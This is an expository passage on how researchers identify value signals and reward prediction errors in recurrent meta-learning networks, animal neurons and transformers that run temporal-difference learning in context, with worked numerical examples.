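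In one simulation, neurons' firing rates followed a random walk unrelated to the action values they were tested against. The usual test still classified 42 per cent of these neurons as encoding the value of one action, when chance should have given about 10 per cent. It also identified 42 per cent of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so passing the test didn't distinguish the two groups. When real recordings were paired with action values from unrelated simulations, 36 per cent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex passed the test, as did 23 per cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Longer experiments don't solve the problem, because the test wrongly treats the extra trials as independent too.

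Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing how well each neuron's activity fits the values from its own session with how well it fits values from other sessions. In one set of earlier rat recordings, the usual analysis classified 32 per cent of neurons as encoding action values. The comparison across sessions reduced this to 3.6 per cent.

Their second objection applies even without drift. They simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly, without computing values, and fitted a Q-learning model to its choices. They then simulated neurons that encoded only the choice probability. The standard analysis classified 38 per cent of these neurons as encoding the value of exactly one action. Choice probability correlates with both fitted values, but in noisy data often only one correlation reaches significance.

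A recurrent meta-learner that kept only the tally could mislead a researcher in the same way. Suppose the fitted Q-values start at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1:

| First two pulls | Tally | Belief in left | $Q_L$ | $Q_R$ | $Q_L - Q_R$ | $Q_L + Q_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays twice | 2 | 0.94 | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.095 | 1.095 |
| Right misses twice | 2 | 0.94 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0.905 |

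The two histories justify the same belief and give the same difference between the Q-values, but the sum of the Q-values differs. The network's state would therefore differ between the histories if it had learned a separate value for each arm, but not if it had kept only the tally. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommend a similar test for neurons, which is to look for activity related to both the sum and the difference of the reward probabilities. In a recurrent network, the researcher must also rule out a leftover trace of the raw history, which would make the states differ even if the network had learned no values.

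In the main reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. They first checked several tests on simulated neurons with realistic drift and no value signal. The ordinary regression again found too many value neurons, while four stricter tests found about the expected 5 per cent. The stricter tests replaced either the behaviour with other real or simulated sessions, or the neural activity with artificial series that drifted in a similar way.

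In the rat recordings, three of the four tests found significant action-value signals in every region except one part of the striatum. The comparison across sessions found them in fewer regions, still including the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. Shin and colleagues argue that this comparison can be too strict. The better side always switched at the start of a new block, and blocks had similar lengths, so values from different sessions were correlated.

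This answers the objection about drift well, at least for their recordings, but it answers the objection about choice probability less well. Many of the neurons that carried action values also carried the sum or difference of those values, and Shin and colleagues conclude that most regions mix these signals in varying proportions. The results support the claim that value-related information is present, but they don't show that the brain computes a separate value for each action and then compares them.

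Researchers who study recurrent networks can avoid much of this difficulty by drawing a new task independently for every episode and running as many episodes as they need. Hidden states still drift within an episode because each one depends on the last, so 500 episodes of 20 pulls are closer to 500 independent samples than to 10,000. Because the tasks are independent, pairing the hidden states from one episode with the values from another, at the same pull, gives a fair estimate of chance performance. This control matters most for restless bandits and long sessions, where a network may go through only a few large changes in value.

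### Value coding as learning proceeds

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed comparison of value signals in recurrent meta-learners and animals. Mice licked one of two ports for water. One port was more likely to receive a reward on each trial, the better port changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning, and a reward stayed at its port until the mouse collected it. Five recurrent networks learned the same task in sessions of 500 trials, with their weights updated only after each session.

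The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices and decoded three quantities from the activity: the difference between the two action values, their sum, and the value of the side just chosen. In the networks, all three became easier to decode over 300 training sessions. The directions that encoded them changed a lot between early sessions and then stabilised, as did the way the networks used past rewards to choose.

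Part of this result follows from the design. Each network had 50 recurrent units for the policy and a separate 50 for the critic, and the decoder used all 100. Training the critic makes its units predict state value, which is closely related to the sum of the action values, while the policy depends on something like their difference. A decoder fitted only to the 50 policy units would show whether they also predicted reward.

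The decoder's target may also have changed during training. Early in training, choices depend little on past rewards, so they only weakly constrain how quickly the fitted model's values should change. Decoding could improve partly because the fitted values become better defined. A researcher could check this by giving early and late versions of a network the same inputs and decoding the same Bayes-adaptive values from both.

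Hattori and colleagues imaged neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of seven mice over many sessions. To deal with slow drift, they decoded the change in value between neighbouring trials from the change in activity, which brought chance accuracy close to zero. Such a decoder might succeed just by recognising the last choice or outcome, but the values were still decodable when the analysis used only left choices, only right choices, only rewarded trials or only unrewarded trials. A stricter check would hold choice and outcome fixed at the same time.

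As the mice learned, signals for the sum of the values and for the chosen value grew stronger, but the signal for the difference between the values, which should matter most for choosing a side, did not. Better choices therefore didn't depend simply on a stronger signal for which side was worth more.

Interventions in the mice gave clearer evidence about where learning takes place. Blocking one form of synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex slowed learning across sessions but had no detectable effect on mice that had already mastered the task. Silencing the region in trained mice removed most of the influence of past rewards on their next choice, and the mice fell back on a preference for one side. These results resemble the division between the outer and inner loops of meta-learning. Hattori and colleagues note that other forms of plasticity might still contribute to learning within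 a session.

Silencing 30 per cent of the networks' recurrent units just before some choices had a similar effect. This is unsurprising because the networks' weights are fixed during a session. Neither intervention isolates value, since silencing cells or units also removes any information they carry about beliefs, past choices and plans.

More recent work in rats suggests that the strength of a value signal may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they searched for rewards in a maze with three patches. The longer a rat stayed in a patch, the less likely its ports were to give a reward, and the chance of reward recovered only when the rat moved to another patch. The rats gradually learned this rule, and in later sessions they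 often left the best patch to visit another briefly, then returned even if the other patch had just rewarded them.

The researchers fitted a behavioural model to estimate the value of switching patches at each moment. Between 30 and 90 per cent of the recorded neurons in each rat responded to this value, and the average strength of the response did not change systematically with learning. But early in learning, a reward and a missed reward pushed the activity of the whole population in opposite directions, while later both tended to push it towards switching, as they should if every visit depletes the patch. The activity also began to reset on the way to a new patch, before the rat had received any result there.

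Sun and colleagues did not show that these changes caused the new behaviour. Their value estimates also depend on a fitted model, as those for the mice do. But the findings suggest a useful test for recurrent meta-learners trained on tasks with a similar rule. A probe fitted to ordinary Q-values would target a quantity that rises after every payout, while the Bayes-adaptive value of staying can fall after one.

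## Reward prediction errors inside and outside the network

Every step of an episode tests the value estimate that came before it. The reward prediction error measures how far out that estimate was:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

In the two-armed problem with two pulls left, no evidence yet and no discounting, the Bayes-adaptive value is 1.18 before the pull and 0.68 after it, whether or not it pays out. A payout therefore gives an error of 1 + 0.68 − 1.18 = 0.5, and a miss gives −0.5. Both results are equally likely, so the errors average zero, as they do wherever the values are correct. If the errors average more than zero in some situation, the value estimate there is too low, and a learning rule can raise it.

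A reward prediction error can occur in three places in a recurrent meta-learner. The outer loop computes one during training and uses it to change the weights. A designer can feed one into the network as an input. The network's activations might also compute one and use it to update their representation of the current task. Only this third kind would suggest an error-driven learning rule inside the network, and the best-known results on prediction errors in these networks concern the other two.

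The outer loop's error usually spans many steps. It adds up the rewards over $k$ steps, adds the value predicted at the end, and subtracts the value predicted at the start. The values in between cancel, so this is a discounted sum of one-step errors:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V_{t+k} - V_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i \delta_{t+i}$$

The training program does this arithmetic outside the network, using the value head's output.

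### Dopamine as the outer loop

In neuroscience, the reward prediction error is best known from research on dopamine. On the standard account, brief rises and dips in dopamine activity signal the error, which then changes the strength of synapses in the striatum so that rewarded actions become more likely. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) starts from two findings that fit this account poorly. The prefrontal cortex also encodes values and the recent history of actions and rewards, as though it ran its own learning procedure, and dopamine responses reflect knowledge of a task's structure that simple reward-driven learning would not provide.

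Wang and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus work as a recurrent meta-learner. Dopamine drives the outer loop by changing synapses slowly over many related tasks, and the prefrontal network's activity becomes a second learning system that carries out the inner loop. The theory requires dopamine to act slowly on these synapses, and they knew of no evidence that a dopamine burst lasting less than a minute could change synaptic strength significantly.

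They tested the idea in six simulations. One copied an experiment in which monkeys chose between two targets, each of which became more likely to give juice the longer the monkey went without choosing it. Prefrontal neurons in the monkeys had encoded the previous choice, its reward, the current values and the upcoming choice. Units in the trained network encoded the same variables, and they encoded the upcoming choice most strongly. But the values of the two actions had a correlation of −0.95, so the analysis included only the value of the left action. A unit that seemed to encode that value could equally have encoded the difference between the two values, which is closely related to the choice.

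The simulation with shifting payout probabilities gives better evidence. The network's fitted learning rate rose in volatile periods, and about 37 per cent of its 48 units tracked whether the current period was stable or volatile. Each test episode switched between stable and volatile only once, halfway through its 200 pulls, so a unit whose activity drifted over the episode could have appeared to track volatility. To control for drift, Wang and colleagues also compared different episodes at the same pull. In that comparison, volatility coding appeared shortly after pull 25, when the payouts in the volatile episodes first swapped.

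They then lowered the output of the two units that tracked volatility most closely, beginning at the start of the volatile period, and the fitted learning rate fell. Lowering the output of two other units by the same amount would show whether the effect was specific to volatility.

Another simulation used Harlow's test of "learning to learn". A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and after six trials a new pair replaced them. With enough practice, monkeys chose correctly from the second trial onwards. The network learned to do the same with pictures on a simulated screen, including pictures that were not in its training, although only 14 of 50 training runs reached the top level of performance. The result of the first choice, right or wrong, is enough to identify the rewarded picture. After thousands of episodes of outer-loop training, the inner loop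 could therefore adapt to a new pair in a single step.

### Errors calculated from the value head

The remaining simulations concern reward prediction errors. In one of the experiments that the standard account struggles to explain, a monkey had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Only one side gave juice at any time, and the rewarded side switched occasionally without warning. Once a monkey discovered that the reward on one side had changed, its dopamine response to the other target also changed, before it had any new experience of that target.

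Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their network's errors. Suppose, to simplify, that only the current trial matters. Before the target appears, the expected reward is 0.5. A target on the rewarded side raises it to 1, an error of 0.5, and a target on the other side lowers it to 0, an error of −0.5. If the left side stops giving rewards, a network that has learned how the sides alternate will give the right-hand target a value of 1 the next time it appears. The error for that target changes from −0.5 to 0.5 without any new reward on that side. The network's hidden states clustered by which side was currently rewarded, and because the value head computed its predictions from those states, the errors reflected the inferred switch.

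Dopamine recordings from mice also fit prediction errors based on beliefs. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* describes mice that trained extensively on two hidden states with different amounts of water and then received amounts in between. The dopamine response did not simply grow with the amount. If the states normally give 1 and 10 drops, for example, 3 drops suggest the small state and are more than expected, while 8 suggest the large state and are less than expected. A larger reward can therefore produce a lower error. Hennig and colleagues took the odour tasks for their value-predicting networks from experiments that also found dopamine errors consistent with beliefs.

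The most widely cited comparison uses the two-step task. On each trial, the agent chooses left or right. Left usually leads to state S1 and right to state S2, but sometimes the opposite happens. The agent then receives either a reward or nothing, and the two states occasionally swap their reward probabilities.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Model-free learning strengthens whichever choice came before a reward, with no record of where choices lead. Model-based learning uses a model of the transitions to work out which choice is best. After a left choice, the two favour these next choices:

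| What followed the left choice | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| S1 (common), reward | Left | Left |
| S1 (common), no reward | Right | Right |
| S2 (rare), reward | Left | Right |
| S2 (rare), no reward | Right | Left |

In Wang and colleagues' version, the common transition had a probability of 0.8. The better state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.1, and these reward probabilities had a 2.5 per cent chance of swapping before each trial. After 10,000 training episodes of 100 trials, the frozen network's choices followed the model-based pattern, although the outer loop that trained it was model-free.

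The researchers then ran a model-based and a model-free algorithm on the same sequence of trials and compared their prediction errors with the network's. The model-based errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the network's errors ($r^2 = 0.89$). Because the two algorithms' errors are partly correlated, the researchers removed the part of the model-free errors that the model-based errors could explain. The remainder accounted for about 0.00006 per cent of the variance in the network's errors. Both figures come from 30 episodes of one trained network.

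This is strong evidence about the value head, but it doesn't show that the hidden state contains an error signal. The researchers calculated the network's errors by putting the rewards and the value head's successive outputs into the formula for $\delta$, rather than decoding them from hidden units. With its weights frozen, the network could have made all its choices without computing an error. The same is true of the networks of Hattori and colleagues, whose outer loop calculated its errors only after each session, too late to guide any choice in that session.

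The name "model-based" can also be misleading here, because the comparison algorithm did more than plan ahead. It kept a belief about which state was currently better and updated it after every outcome. The close match shows that the value head's predictions changed much as a belief tracker's would.

### Errors supplied as an input

A prefrontal network that learns within a task needs some information about rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest that this information could come from the taste of juice or from dopamine. In their last simulation, they explored the dopamine possibility with two separate networks, a critic and an actor. The critic received the rewards and predicted value, and the program calculated the prediction error from the critic's output. The actor chose the actions and received this error in place of the reward. This design behaved much like the original on the earlier tasks.

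The researchers then altered the error in a task with two levers. The safe lever always gave a reward of 1, while the risky lever gave 4 with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.125, depending on the episode. The actor had to try each lever five times before choosing freely for 20 pulls. It chose the risky lever less when the researchers subtracted 4 from the error after each reward on that lever, and more when they added 1 after each miss. Rats had shifted their choices in the same directions when experimenters blocked or triggered dopamine at those moments. On the standard account, the manipulation works by changing the rats' synapses. The simulated network's weights were fixed, so the altered error could affect its choices only as information.

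Here an error does drive the inner loop, but only because the designers supplied it as an input. A probe that found the error in the actor's hidden state would have found one of the actor's inputs. The actor also might not use the error to correct a stored value. The error was its only information about whether a lever had produced a reward, and subtracting 4 from the error after a win gives the actor roughly the input it would have received after a miss.

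Later work makes it doubtful that dopamine has this role in the brain, at least in the two-step task. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained mice on a version in which left and right choices led to an upper or a lower reward port. A reward at one port raised the dopamine response if that port became available on the next trial, and lowered it if the other port became available instead. The mice had evidently learned that one hidden variable governed both ports, and their dopamine prediction errors reflected this.

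The researchers then stimulated dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome, when the natural responses were largest. This had no significant effect on the next choice. The data were about 21 times more likely if stimulation did nothing than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons at the same moment had no effect either. The stimulation itself worked, since it made mice start the next trial sooner. The same stimulation just after the left or right choice also made them more likely to repeat that choice. Real rewards strongly affected the next choice, so they must have acted through something other than dopamine activity at the outcome.

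Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced these results with a two-part model. A recurrent network, representing the cortex, learned only to predict the next observation. A feedforward network, representing the basal ganglia, received the recurrent network's activity as input and learned values and actions from prediction errors. The recurrent activity came to track which port was better. Rewards changed the next choice by changing this activity, while the prediction errors only adjusted the feedforward network's weights. An error after poking the upper port strengthens that poke when the upper port is lit, but this does not affect the next choice between left and right.

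This model trains the recurrent part on prediction, whereas the theory of Wang and colleagues trains it on reward. In both, an error that reflects the belief can be visible even though it is not used to update the belief.

### Why tracking a belief looks like correcting an error

Even with no value head and no error among its inputs, a network that tracks a belief will seem to learn from prediction errors. Suppose the belief gives the chosen arm's payout probability $q$ a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. The mean is also the probability that the next pull pays. Bayes' rule reweights each possible $q$ by $q$ after a payout and by $1-q$ after a miss, so the new mean $m'$ is

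$$m' = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{m} = m + \frac{v}{m} \quad \text{after a payout,}$$

$$m' = \frac{m - \mathbb{E}[q^2]}{1-m} = m - \frac{v}{1-m} \quad \text{after a miss.}$$

With $r$ equal to 1 or 0, a single formula covers both cases:

$$m' - m = a\,(r - m), \qquad a = \frac{v}{m(1-m)}$$

The estimate moves by a fraction $a$ of the gap between the reward and its expected value. Like the Q-learning update described earlier, this has the form of a delta rule, which corrects an estimate by some fraction of its latest error. Here the delta rule follows exactly from Bayes' rule for rewards of 0 or 1, whatever the belief about $q$.

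In the two-armed problem, the left arm pays with probability 0.8 or 0.2. At a belief of 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.09, so $a$ = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. A payout moves the estimate by 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, to the familiar 0.68. Pulls of the left arm from other points in the tally give:

| Lead of left | Belief in left | Expected payout, $m$ | Step size, $a$ | $m$ after a payout | $m$ after a miss |
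|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The tally changes by exactly 1 each time, however surprising the result. A network could add and subtract 1 without ever comparing a reward with a prediction, and a plot of its expected payouts would still show large changes after surprising results and small ones after expected results. The update can look like counting or like error correction, depending on the scale the researcher chooses.

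It is also easy to decode an error from such a network. Rearranging the update gives

$$r - m' = (1-a)(r - m)$$

The latest reward minus the new estimate equals the prediction error multiplied by $1-a$, where $1-a$ lies between 0.64 and 0.97 in the table. The latest reward is an input, and the hidden state probably still carries a trace of it. If a linear probe can read both that reward and the new estimate, it can also read a close approximation to the prediction error, even if the network never computed that error.

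Prediction errors can also be decoded from networks whose task doesn't involve reward. *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* (2026) examined recurrent networks that were trained for perception and tested on musical compositions. A linear readout of the hidden state recovered the difference between the current observation and the one predicted from earlier observations. Because the hidden state may carry those observations anyway, the researchers counted the error as encoded only if the readout beat the strictest of three benchmarks. Larger networks met this criterion, but those with fewer than 32 units showed no clear sign of encoding the error. The size of each change in the hidden state also correlated with the error. Keeping any estimate up to date involves prediction errors of this kind.

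A decoded error alone therefore can't distinguish a delta rule from Bayesian filtering, the step-by-step updating of a belief. The step size is more informative. Suppose each arm has its own payout probability and every value is equally likely beforehand. After $n$ pulls of an arm, the Bayesian step size $a$ is $1/(n+3)$. An arm with one payout and one miss and an arm with ten of each both have an expected payout of 0.5. Another payout produces the same error of 0.5 on both, but a Bayesian estimate rises by 0.10 on the first arm and by 0.02 on the second. A delta rule with a fixed step size would raise both by the same amount.

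The order of events offers another test. In the original two-armed problem, after one payout and one miss on the left arm, the correct estimate for that arm returns to 0.5 in either order. A delta rule with a fixed step size of 0.36 ends at 0.44 if the miss comes last and 0.56 if the payout comes last. The estimate for the unpulled arm can also distinguish the two methods. A payout on the left lowers the correct estimate for the right arm by as much as it raises the estimate for the left, whereas a simple delta rule leaves the right arm's estimate unchanged.

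Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, developed a way to visualize such comparisons. They fitted networks, some with only one or two units, to the choices of individual animals and people, then plotted how much each outcome changed the log odds of a choice against the log odds beforehand. They found variable learning rates that standard models had missed, and they also apply the approach to meta-learners. For the belief in the two-armed problem, the plot should be flat, because every result shifts the log odds by 1.39, the logarithm of 4. If an agent's log odds instead depend on values updated by a fixed delta rule, a payout should shift the log odds less as the estimate for that arm approaches 1.

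The volatility simulation meets part of this standard. The step size that Wang and colleagues inferred from the network's choices rose and fell with uncertainty about the environment, as Bayesian inference predicts, and it changed when they lowered the volatility units. A delta rule with a fixed step size cannot produce these changes. But a delta rule whose step size always equals $a$ gives exactly the Bayesian estimates, so neither choices nor estimates can distinguish it from Bayesian inference.

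Some networks do run temporal-difference learning in their activations, but a successful probe for the error would not be enough to identify them. It would leave open whether some part of the network computes the error and whether that error then changes the estimate. To test this, a researcher could shift the supposed error at one step and check whether the estimate moves by $a$ times the shift and stays there. The edit would have to leave the stored reward and the stored estimate untouched, which is difficult if the probe's direction is just a combination of the two.

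### Planning, or recognising the situation

The two-step results raise a similar problem about planning, because agents can choose in the model-based pattern without looking ahead. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents that do this. They used a simplified task, close to the one Wang and colleagues later adopted, because planning hardly increases reward in the original human version, where a planner and a model-free agent both earned rewards on about 56 per cent of trials. In the simplified task, the planner earned rewards on 65 per cent of trials and the model-free agent on 59 per cent.

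The simplification allows shortcuts because the task's structure repeats. An agent that Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue" goes left after a reward in S1 or a miss in S2, and right otherwise. These choices are the same as the model-based choices in the table above. The agent responds only to the latest trial, so an analysis that covers several past trials will expose it.

Akam and colleagues' "latent-state" agent is much harder to detect. It keeps a belief about which second state is currently better and updates it with Bayes' rule, allowing for a small chance that the states have swapped since the last trial. It then follows a fixed rule, going left when S1 is probably better and right when S2 is. This is an amortized policy, because the right action for each belief is built into the rule and the agent doesn't need a model of where left leads. The agent earned about as much as the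 planner. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to their simulated choices, but they used 100,000 trials per agent. They warn that this would be harder with real subjects, who provide less data and may mix strategies.

Prediction errors don't settle the matter, because the two strategies can assign identical values. Let $b$ be the belief that S1 is the better state in the task of Wang and colleagues. A planner values S1 at $0.1 + 0.8b$ and S2 at $0.9 - 0.8b$, and combines them using the transition probabilities:

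$$Q_{\text{left}} = 0.8\,(0.1 + 0.8b) + 0.2\,(0.9 - 0.8b) = 0.26 + 0.48b$$

An agent that doesn't plan can store two numbers for going left, the average reward when S1 is better (0.74) and the average reward when S2 is better (0.26). Weighting them by its belief $b$ that S1 is better gives $0.74b + 0.26(1-b) = 0.26 + 0.48b$, the same value the planning agent computes. If both agents also assign the same values to the second states, they will have the same prediction errors on every trial, so the $r^2$ of 0.89 is equally good evidence for either.

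Choices can separate the strategies if the planner learns about each state independently, as Akam and colleagues' simulated planner does. Suppose both states start out equal, and S1 then gives a reward on two visits and nothing on the third. With a learning rate of 0.5, the planner's value for S1 goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.88 and 0.44, while S2 stays at 0.5, so the planner now prefers to go right. The latent-state agent's belief in S1 goes from 0.5 to 0.88, 0.96 and 0.72, so it still goes left.

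In further analyses, Wang and colleagues ruled out the reward-as-cue strategy because their network earned more than that strategy could, and because the strategy fitted the network's choices significantly worse. The planner and the latent-state agent fitted about equally well, and the small difference between them disappeared once the planner took into account that the two states' chances of reward are linked. Wang and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out the latent-state strategy.

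Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, examined the hidden states of networks trained on the same kind of task. The states fell into groups according to the second state reached on the last trial and whether it had given a reward. Within each group the hidden states lay along a curve, and their position on it roughly matched the probability of each action. Model-based and latent-state models fitted the choices best overall, but only the latent-state model predicted choice probabilities that agreed with the network's from trial to trial. Further training brought the networks closer to the latent-state pattern.

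This is the most direct evidence on what the networks learn in the two-step task, but it comes from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes. Ji-An and Mattar call the representation an "augmented" latent state because it keeps the latest events as well as something like a belief. Such a state contains both the last reward and the current estimate, so a decoder could recover a prediction error from it even if the network never subtracts one from the other.

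Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions, so that left comes to lead mostly to S2, which could make the shortcut harder. A planner that tracks the transitions adjusts easily, while a latent-state agent needs beliefs about both the transitions and the rewards, and a rule that combines them. With enough training, a recurrent network might learn that rule, since there are only four combinations.

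For this reason Wang and colleagues built a task with over a billion possible reward arrangements, far too many to store. The network moved through 32 states whose connections never changed, but the rewards attached to them were shuffled in every episode and shown to the network at the start. It had five steps to "ponder" before it could act, then five moves. On arrangements it had not seen in training, it came close to the best possible return and outperformed an agent that always took the shortest path to the largest reward. So these networks can learn something that works like planning, even if they don't need it in the two-step task. During the five pondering steps, the value head's output correlated more and more closely with the reward the network would go on to earn, although no new reward had arrived to correct it.

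## Networks whose activations run a recognisable learning rule

In the pondering task, the value head's predictions improved without any new reward, so the network must have been computing something from information it already held. Researchers can't tell which procedure it followed from its choices and predictions alone, but in a simple enough network they can compare the weights with a known learning algorithm. They have done this for temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly corrects value estimates using their prediction errors. The strongest results come from transformers, which process past inputs differently from recurrent networks.

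### Reading the whole history at once

A transformer keeps a separate vector, or token, for each step of an episode and passes all the tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each token a sum of information from the others, weighted by how well the tokens match. A transformer with ten layers can therefore process the same history ten times, whereas a recurrent network processes it once and afterwards can use only what its hidden state has retained.

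Like a recurrent meta-learner, a trained transformer has fixed weights, so a transformer that runs a learning rule shows that a network with fixed weights can do so. It is weaker evidence that recurrent meta-learners run such rules, because transformers are much better suited to rules that need several passes through the history.

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) studied policy evaluation, which means predicting value without choosing actions. The transformer receives a context, which is a series of states and rewards produced by a fixed policy, and predicts the value of a queried state. Each state $s$ has a feature vector $\phi(s)$, and the estimate of its value is the weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$. Transitions, rewards and features change from task to task, so no single $w$ would work for every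 task. To keep the mathematics manageable, the researchers used linear attention, which uses the match scores as they are. Standard transformers first apply a softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

### One layer, one update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues found weights for which each layer performs one temporal-difference update on $w$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the update is

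$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_j \big(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l \cdot \phi_{j+1} - w_l \cdot \phi_j\big)\,\phi_j$$

where $l$ counts layers and $j$ counts the transitions in the context. The bracket is the prediction error for one transition. Multiplying it by $\phi_j$ assigns the correction to the features of the state where the error occurred, and the sum collects the corrections from the whole context before $w$ changes.

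Each context token holds the features of a state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward between them. The layers change only the last entry, which starts as the reward. No token contains $w$, but after $l$ layers the last entry of each context token equals the prediction error for its transition under $w_l$. The queried state has its own token, whose last entry is the negative of that state's estimated value.

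In an example with two states, A and B have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two numbers in $w$ are their values. State A leads to B with no reward, B leads to A with a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The context contains each transition once. $w$ starts at (0, 0), so the errors equal the rewards, 0 and 1. The first layer adds 1 × (0, 1) to $w$, making it (0, 1). B's value is now 1, so the transition from A to B has an error of 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 0.5, and the second layer raises the value of A.

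| Layer | Error from A to B | Error from B to A | Value of A afterwards | Value of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

The true values are 0.67 and 1.33, and the larger of the two remaining mistakes halves with every layer.

Attention produces these numbers directly. In each layer, token $i$ adds its error, multiplied by $\phi_i \cdot (\gamma\phi_{j+1} - \phi_j)$, to the error of token $j$. In the first layer, the token for B to A has an error of 1, so it adds 0.5 to the error of the token for A to B and −1 to its own. This changes the errors from 0 and 1 to 0.5 and 0, matching the table's second row.

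The errors in the constructed transformer are activations that each layer uses to produce the next estimate, whereas researchers calculate a value head's errors from its outputs. Changing one of these activations between layers would change the final prediction by an amount that can be calculated from the formula.

### What fixed weights can do

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also found weights for three related algorithms, including one that spreads each error back over several earlier states. When they compared the constructed transformers with the ordinary algorithms over 40 layers, the outputs differed only by rounding error. With 15 layers and a single set of weights, the average prediction error over 300 random tasks fell as the context grew.

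*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proves that the output approaches the true value as the number of layers grows. After $L$ layers, the error is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest true value, or about 4 per cent of that value when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L = 30$. The proof requires an unusually helpful context that lists every state once, with the exact average of the features that follow it.

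In *Beyond Linear Attention* (May 2026), Xie, Chen and colleagues constructed a transformer that uses ordinary softmax attention instead of linear attention. Each layer adjusts its estimate of a state's value by a weighted average of the prediction errors in the context, with more weight on errors from similar states. They proved that the estimates converge if enough of each state's attention goes to transitions that start from that same state. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, that share must exceed 95 per cent. When this condition holds, the error shrinks with depth until it reaches a floor set by the length of the context.

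*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses a single layer of linear attention that runs repeatedly. Each run generates a token containing an updated $w$, which becomes part of the next run's input. The analysis uses a context of one sampled sequence of states instead of exact averages, and again the error falls to a floor that a longer context lowers. This transformer is closer to a recurrent network because it carries an explicit state from one step to the next under a fixed update, but it still rereads every transition at every step.

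Wang, Blaser and colleagues report two negative results for recurrent networks. A recurrent network without a nonlinearity can't run temporal-difference learning, because its output is a weighted sum of its inputs and the update has to multiply an error by a feature. They also trained a network with three layers of four tanh units on 4,000 tasks. Its predictions improved during training, but once it was trained, they got worse as the context grew longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that common nonlinearities don't solve the problem in general.

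That suspicion goes well beyond the evidence, which is one very small network of a basic type. The LSTM units in many recurrent meta-learners have gates, and gates multiply. Consider one LSTM unit that stores the value $Q$ of the left arm of a bandit. Its forget gate sets how much of the old value to keep, and its input gate sets how much of the latest payout $r$ to add. If the gates are 0.9 and 0.1 after a pull on the left, the stored value becomes

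$$0.9\,Q + 0.1\,r = Q + 0.1\,(r - Q)$$

which is the Q-learning update with a learning rate of 0.1. After a pull on the right, gates close to 1 and 0 leave the value almost unchanged. The network receives its last action as an input, so the gates have the information they need.

A gated recurrent network can therefore run a simple learning rule in one pass, at least for bandits. Unlike the transformer, the gated unit never subtracts a prediction from a reward, so the absence of an error signal in such a network does not show that it has no learning rule.

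### What training finds

Training small transformers often produces such weights. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer whose layers shared one set of weights, all of them free to change. The 4,000 training tasks were random versions of a ten-state chain in which most moves go one or two states ahead. The outer loop rewarded only accurate value predictions, however the network made them. Averaged over 30 training runs, the learned weights closely matched the temporal-difference construction, apart from their overall scale. The pattern also appeared, with some noise, in tasks based on balancing a pole on a cart.

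Training did not always reach the same solution. A one-layer transformer learned weights that ignore the next state. Because its estimate starts at zero, the errors in its only update equal the rewards, and the network adds up features weighted by reward. This is formally one step of temporal-difference learning, but the network never corrects a prediction. When the researchers gave each of three layers its own weights, part of the pattern faded in the deeper layers, although the outputs still closely followed the algorithm's. With softmax attention, they compared only the outputs, not the weights, and found a similar but looser match.

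Temporal-difference learning did not emerge when either the transitions or the features were the same in every training task. This fits the amortized account given earlier, because the network can store anything constant across tasks in its weights during training, which leaves less to work out from the context.

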